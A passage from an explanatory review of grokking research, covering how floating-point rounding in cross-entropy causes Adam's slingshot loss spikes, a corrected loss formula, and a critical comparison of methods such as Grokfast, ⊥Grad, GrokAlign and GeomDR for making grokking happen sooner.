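Examples nearer the boundary between classes have a larger q, so their features drift faster. The growth leads to a spike only when this drift eventually pushes some of their margins below the rounding limit. The correct class's gradient then returns abruptly, while Adam is still dividing by an average of recent gradient sizes that is very small and can't catch up in one step.

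Liu and colleagues estimated the size of the resulting step from measured values. The average gradient before the spike was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the returning gradient was at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With their settings for Adam's running averages, this gives an update of about 0.0004 per weight. The observed updates in the last layer had two sharp peaks, at 0.0004 and −0.0004, up from a typical size of about 0.00001. Because so many weights move this far at once, the network's predictions become almost random.

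### Testing the explanation

Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, and everything else in 32-bit, eliminated the spikes. Subtracting the average from the logit gradients at each step, which forces them to sum to zero again, also eliminated them. This second test, the zero-sum projection, is more specific because it doesn't change the precision and removes only the imbalance that, according to the theory, causes the spikes.

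In another run, Liu and colleagues switched from Adam to plain gradient descent as soon as the training loss reached exactly zero, and set the learning rate to 100,000. A spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam. The network then diverged for good, whereas Adam can shrink its steps after a spike and recover. Adam's division by the gradient's size therefore has two effects: it produces huge steps when gradients are tiny, and it lets the cycle repeat.

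The results across architectures also fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, spikes appeared in all 20 runs of four network types but not in ResNet18, a convolutional network in which q kept falling quickly. Placing batch normalization, which subtracts the average features, directly before the last layer prevented the spikes.

This evidence counts heavily against Thilak and colleagues' suggestion that high curvature triggers slingshots. Liu and colleagues trained a narrow network that had loss spikes both early and late in training. In 64-bit arithmetic, only the early ones remained. They attribute the early spikes to curvature and the late ones to rounding. Raising epsilon to 10⁻⁵ removes slingshots, they argue, because it limits the size of Adam's steps.

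### A corrected cross-entropy

Barron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed the error from the loss itself in October 2026. Standard software computes the correct class's gradient as

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

They rewrite it as

−e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. In the second, e^(−m) is also in the numerator, where it isn't added to 1, so it isn't lost when the denominator rounds to 1. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, this formula gives the correct gradient, about −3 × 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, it works until the margin reaches about 88, where e^(−m) is too small to store. Maaz found that the code in the first version of the paper returned invalid gradients for some extreme logits. Barron and colleagues have corrected the code and say that their experiments used different code without this bug.

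With the corrected loss, the slingshots disappeared. The margins also settled at a predictable level when Barron and colleagues used weight decay. Adam's steps shrink once the gradients, which are roughly proportional to e^(−m), fall below epsilon. Weight decay then stops any further growth at a margin of about

log(1/epsilon)

With Adam's default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, the margin would settle at 18.4. This is just above the 32-bit limit of 16.6, so a network with the standard loss reaches the limit before its margin can settle. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁷, the margin would settle at 16.1, below the limit. Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's steps, and the margins kept rising.

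Barron and colleagues compared their correction with the two earlier remedies on addition modulo 31, using a one-layer transformer with weight decay. The table gives the average test accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Loss | epsilon = 10⁻⁸ | epsilon = 10⁻¹² | epsilon = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Corrected cross-entropy | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Zero-sum projection | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
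| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

The zero-sum projection fails at small epsilons because it doesn't restore the lost gradient. It spreads the correction evenly over all classes, so the correct class gets only 1/31 of the push it should have.

### Whether the spikes help

Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy on modular division jump at each spike, until it reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that a spike moves the network out of a poor solution and lets it resume training from a better point. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

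Barron and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what else controls the weight norm. With weight decay, the spikes only did harm. In the first column of the table, test accuracy was 94% with spikes and 100% without. The difference is modest, since accuracy with the standard loss varied by about five percentage points between runs, but models trained with the corrected loss also grokked faster in all five runs.

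The damage was much greater in a two-layer network that learned a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay or layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size. The network reached 61% test accuracy by about step 1,250 with either loss. The standard loss then spiked and accuracy fell to 23%, while training with the corrected loss continued smoothly and reached 85%. So a network can generalize fairly well without weight decay or spikes. This run used an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁶, far below the default, which lets Adam take even larger steps when a gradient returns.

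Barron and colleagues suggest that spikes can help by accident in networks with layer normalization and no weight decay. They place Thilak and colleagues' experiments in this category. Enlarging the weights that come before the normalization doesn't change the logits, but each later step then changes their direction less, so a spike would act like a reduction in the learning rate. They report no experiment on this. The explanation also doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' results well, because the main transformer they trained on modular division apparently had no layer normalization.

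Neither paper shows whether Thilak and colleagues' setup still groks without the spikes. Liu and colleagues removed the spikes but don't report the test accuracy of those runs, and Barron and colleagues' experiments without weight decay used other tasks and a different kind of network. Training the original transformer on modular division with the corrected loss, and no other changes, would settle the question. Grokking at the usual time would mean the spikes are a side effect, while grokking much later or never would mean they help the model grok in that setting, even though a rounding error causes them.

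### Rounding errors in larger models

Liu and colleagues also looked for collapse in a language model with 110 million parameters, trained on web text without weight decay. Each training step covered about 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and roughly 4,000 of them had a loss of exactly zero. These were highly predictable tokens, such as the "org" in "example.org".

A collapse of 3% of the tokens is too small to set off a slingshot. The other tokens still have normal gradients, which keep Adam's record of recent gradient sizes up to date and its steps moderate. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in an image classifier trained on small batches. After a million steps, about half of its examples had collapsed and the loss had not spiked, but the logits still grew unusually fast.

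In the language model, higher precision made logit growth worse. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some words being far more common than others, which gives the last layer a large average row even without rounding errors. This row and the features then strengthen each other in the same direction. Rounding pushes them in opposite directions, which partly limits the growth. Subtracting the average row stabilized the logits.

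Barron and colleagues say that the extreme margins in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training. This is consistent with a few thousand tokens collapsing at each step, because a slingshot requires nearly the whole batch to collapse. The risk depends on both the model and the number format. Liu and colleagues' language model ran mostly in bfloat16 but computed its loss in 32-bit precision. If it had also computed the loss in bfloat16, every token predicted with more than about 99.6% confidence would have collapsed.

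## Since 2024: Methods to make grokking happen sooner

If something specific delays grokking, removing it should make grokking happen sooner, so a method that shortens the delay can also test an explanation for it. Lowering alpha shortened the delay, as the lazy-training explanation predicts. Grokfast, the best-known method, is based on the simpler observation that a grokking network fits its training data quickly and generalizes slowly.

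In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) treat each weight's gradient as a signal that varies over training. One part of the signal changes from step to step, for example because each step uses a different random batch, while another part keeps the same direction for many steps. They assume that the fast-varying part leads to overfitting and the slow-varying part to generalization, so strengthening the slow part should make generalization happen sooner.

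### How Grokfast filters the gradient

The first version stores recent gradients, 100 of them in the main experiment, and adds their average to the current one:

new gradient = gradient + gain × average of the last 100 gradients

The optimizer then uses the new gradient in place of the original. Storing 100 gradients takes a lot of memory, so the second version keeps only a running average:

running average = momentum × previous running average + (1 − momentum) × gradient

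new gradient = gradient + gain × running average

The momentum determines how far back the running average reaches, which is about 50 steps for a momentum of 0.98. With that momentum and a gain of 2, the filter triples a steady gradient but enlarges one that flips sign at every step by only about 2%. If the gradient stays at 1, the running average approaches 1, so the new gradient approaches 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the running average alternates between about 0.01 and −0.01, because (1 − 0.98)/(1 + 0.98) is about 0.01, and the new gradient alternates between about 1.02 and −1.02.

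The effect is less direct with Adam, because Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, which largely cancels a uniform tripling. The filter matters mainly when a weight's gradient mixes a steady part with fluctuations, because it increases the steady part's share. Lee and colleagues prove that, for gradient descent with momentum, filtering the gradients is equivalent to filtering the weight updates, but they rely on experiments for Adam.

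### Where the fifty-fold speed-up comes from

Grokfast's main reported result is that it makes grokking more than 50 times faster, measured in steps to 95% validation accuracy for a two-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97. The network needed 39,890 steps without the filter or weight decay, and 2,940 with the filter alone, which is 13.57 times fewer. Adding weight decay cut the steps by another factor of 3.72, for a total speedup of about 50. Each step took 2.4 times as long with the stored gradients, so the actual time fell by a factor of 20.5.

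The headline fifty-fold speedup compares a network that has both the filter and weight decay with one that has neither. Lee and colleagues report that the same weight decay without the filter made training unstable, so they credit the combination. But they don't report how long grokking takes with well-chosen weight decay and no filter. In one programmer's informal test on modular arithmetic, a network trained that way grokked in about 2,000 steps. If that also holds in Lee and colleagues' setup, weight decay alone would account for most of the speedup.

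Another experiment by Lee and colleagues weakens the premise that fast-varying gradients only cause overfitting. They trained a network normally for 500 steps, until it had fitted the data, and then gave it only the averaged gradients. It did not converge, though under that premise it should no longer have needed the fast-varying ones. When they instead kept the original gradient and switched on the usual filter at step 500, the network grokked after 1,920 steps, sooner than with the filter on from the start.

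So slow gradients alone aren't enough, even after the network has fitted its data. They could still matter more for generalization than fast ones. An average over 100 steps includes gradients computed for earlier weights, and this lag can destabilize training whatever the slow gradients contain.

Lee and colleagues also found that the network trained with Grokfast ended up 16 times closer to its initial weights than the baseline did. They take this as a sign that Grokfast leads to a different, nearer solution. But here too the baseline had no weight decay, so its weights could keep growing, which may account for much of the extra distance.

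On MNIST, Grokfast shortened the delay 22-fold and raised the final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%. The gain in this run was 0.1, so the filter enlarged even a steady gradient by only 10%. The run also used a weight decay of 2, which is a more likely cause of such a large change. A later test in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It used the same gain and momentum on MNIST but kept weight decay at 0.01 both with and without the filter. With cross-entropy, the network took 2,230 epochs with Grokfast and 2,070 without it.

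### ⊥Grad and the cause of the delay

Prieto and colleagues designed ⊥Grad to block naïve loss minimization by keeping training from simply lengthening the weights. It removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weight vector w:

new gradient = g − (w · g / w · w) × w

For example, let w be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let g be (−2, −1). Then w · g is −10 and w · w is 25, so the projected gradient is (−2, −1) + 0.4 × (3, 4) = (−0.8, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step would lengthen the weight vector from 5 to 5.2. The ⊥Grad step changes the vector's direction but barely changes its length, which becomes 5.001. Prieto and colleagues prove that a small enough ⊥Grad step still lowers the loss, unless the projected gradient is zero.

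A transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 with gradient descent and ⊥Grad, without weight decay, reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. In a network with two hidden layers learning addition, ⊥Grad was also faster than the best weight decay setting tried. With ⊥Grad, training and test accuracy reached 100% almost together, whereas the network with weight decay fitted its training data first and generalized later. Increasing weight decay also shortened this delay, but at a strength of 8 the network never fully generalized.

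This is better evidence about the cause of the delay than a speed-up from Grokfast, because ⊥Grad removes one specific part of the gradient and keeps the rest. If the delay disappears, that part probably caused it, but it could have done so in more than one way. Scaling up the logits shrinks the gradients, and a longer weight vector turns less for a step of a given size. ⊥Grad prevents both, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of large logits from that of slower turning.

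### Equal speed in every direction

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the delay to gradients that are much larger in some directions than in others. In their example, a linear model, gradient descent is slow to correct the weight on an input that varies little, as in Levi and colleagues' model. If v is that input's variance, each step multiplies the error in its weight by about 1 − learning rate × v. With a learning rate of 0.1 and v = 0.001, halving the error takes about 6,900 steps. The model can classify all its training examples correctly long before then and still fail on test examples that depend on this weight.

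If every direction is equally fast, each step multiplies the error by 1 − learning rate, so halving the error takes about seven steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Egalitarian Gradient Descent applies this idea to neural networks. The gradient for a layer is a matrix made up of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The method keeps the directions and makes all the singular values equal.

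On modular addition and multiplication, networks trained this way grokked within a few epochs, while test accuracy stayed flat for a long time under plain gradient descent. A simpler version, which only rescales each column of the gradient matrix to the same length, also sped up grokking on addition but not on multiplication. Plain gradient descent is a slow baseline for these tasks because its steps shrink along with the gradients. In a similar task, Prieto and colleagues found that many of its updates eventually became too small to change a 32-bit weight. Adam largely avoids this problem, so a comparison with Adam would be a better test of equalizing directions.

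Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob describe Egalitarian Gradient Descent as a simplified form of Grokfast, since both strengthen weak but useful parts of the gradient. Muon, an optimizer developed for ordinary training, combines the smoothing in Grokfast with the equal speeds of Egalitarian Gradient Descent by approximately equalizing the singular values of a running average of gradients.

### Head-to-head tests

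*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) penalizes large changes in a network's output in response to small changes in its input. It adds a term to the loss that measures the size of the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. In a network without bias terms whose output is piecewise linear, the output for x is the Jacobian at x multiplied by x. Any part of the Jacobian at right angles to x has no effect on this output, so the ordinary loss does not penalize it. That part can still cause errors on nearby inputs, and the added term shrinks it.

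Walker and colleagues compared GrokAlign with Grokfast on MNIST, using networks with enlarged initial weights. With cross-entropy loss, GrokAlign cut the number of steps needed to reach 85% test accuracy by a factor of 7.56 relative to the baseline, and Grokfast didn't help. With squared-error loss, the factors were 1.69 for GrokAlign and 1.08 for Grokfast. On modular addition, GrokAlign sped up grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformer only when the embeddings, the vectors that represent the numbers, stayed fixed during training. Walker and colleagues suggest that GrokAlign's penalty otherwise works against the algorithm this transformer normally learns.

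Their 2026 paper on sparse data added more tasks and ⊥Grad, which it calls OrthoGrad. All methods used the same weight decay as the baseline. The table gives the average number of epochs until the network grokked. All ten runs grokked unless the table gives a smaller number.

| Task | Baseline | Grokfast | ⊥Grad | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with noisy inputs | 148 | 148 | 59 (2 runs) | 97 |
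| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 1,629 (9 runs) | 242 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 7,300 (1 run) | no run grokked | 1,170 |
| Modular addition | 265 | 251 | no run grokked | 166 |

None of Grokfast's improvements was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues used mild settings, with a gain of 0.1 in every task. They chose these settings by trying two gains and two momentum values on one random seed, so a wider search might have found better ones.

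⊥Grad works in some setups and fails in others. It fails on MNIST with squared error, probably because fitting the labels under that loss, unlike under cross-entropy, requires outputs of a particular size. The network's weights started at four times their usual size, and ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that could shrink them, so only a weak weight decay can do so.

*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) compares weight decay with Kazanskii's own method, GeomDR, on addition modulo 97, using a fully connected network trained on 30% of the addition table. GeomDR penalizes hidden features for varying in more than a chosen number of directions, and it starts only after the network has had time to fit the training data.

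| Method | Average steps to grok | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | none within 500,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Weight decay 0.1 | 362,100 | 4 of 5 |
| Weight decay 0.1 with Grokfast | 372,100 | 5 of 5 |
| Weight decay 1.0 | 27,200 | 5 of 5 |
| GeomDR | 7,000 | 10 of 10 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 made grokking 13 times faster, while the best Grokfast setting did not make it faster on average. However, the test conditions were unfavorable to Grokfast. Kazanskii used a momentum of 0.999, which averages over about 1,000 steps, whereas Lee and colleagues recommend 0.8 to 0.99. Every step also used the whole training set, so there was no random variation between batches for the filter to smooth out.

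GeomDR's headline 52-fold speed-up has the same weakness as Grokfast's, because it is measured against a baseline with a weight decay of 0.1. Against a weight decay of 1.0, the speed-up is about fourfold, and even this depends heavily on one run. The five runs with a weight decay of 1.0 had a standard deviation of 43,900 steps, which is larger than their mean. The slowest run must therefore have taken more than 80,000 steps, and the other four can have averaged at most about 13,000. In a transformer, GeomDR gave a twofold speed-up, but in a transformer four times as wide it stopped four of five runs from grokking, although all five grokked without it.

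Most of these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a rival method and usually tuned it more thoroughly. Kazanskii tried more than 30 settings of GeomDR on modular addition but only five values of Grokfast's gain. The low scores for Grokfast are therefore weaker evidence than the strong results for plain weight decay, which none of these researchers had a reason to favor.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

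The papers also define grokking speed differently. Walker and colleagues count grokking as complete when test accuracy first passes a threshold, which ranges from 80% on MNIST to 99% on modular addition. Kazanskii requires test accuracy to stay above 99.9% of training accuracy for 100 steps, with training accuracy at 100%.

This difference can change which method ranks first. The programmer who questioned Grokfast's baseline also tried a simple alternative, a strong penalty on the squared weights that starts once training accuracy reaches 99%. It first reached the target accuracy sooner than a tuned Grokfast on addition and subtraction, and tied with it on multiplication. But its accuracy was unstable afterward, so it could lose that lead if accuracy had to stay high. Holding the target for 100 steps is also a short test, because a network whose loss spikes every few thousand steps could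 pass it and later fall below the target again.

How failed runs are counted matters just as much. In the XOR task, ⊥Grad has the best average, 59 epochs, but this includes only the two runs that grokked. Kazanskii counts a failed run as if it had grokked at the end of the training budget. Under that rule, with Walker and colleagues' limit of 1,000 epochs, ⊥Grad would average about 810 epochs and drop from first place to last.

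### Tasks that don't normally grok

Nearly all of these speed-ups come from tasks that researchers set up to produce grokking, using small training sets or enlarged initial weights. Lee and colleagues also report faster learning on movie reviews and a dataset of molecules, but both setups came from *Omnigrok*, which had adapted them to produce grokking. Walker and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, where GrokAlign made it more robust to deliberately altered images, a useful result but a different one from faster generalization.

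Prieto and colleagues ran the most direct test on ordinary tasks, comparing final accuracy with and without ⊥Grad. ⊥Grad raised the accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 from 60.0% to 62.7%, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and in the small language model, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, much less than StableMax did.
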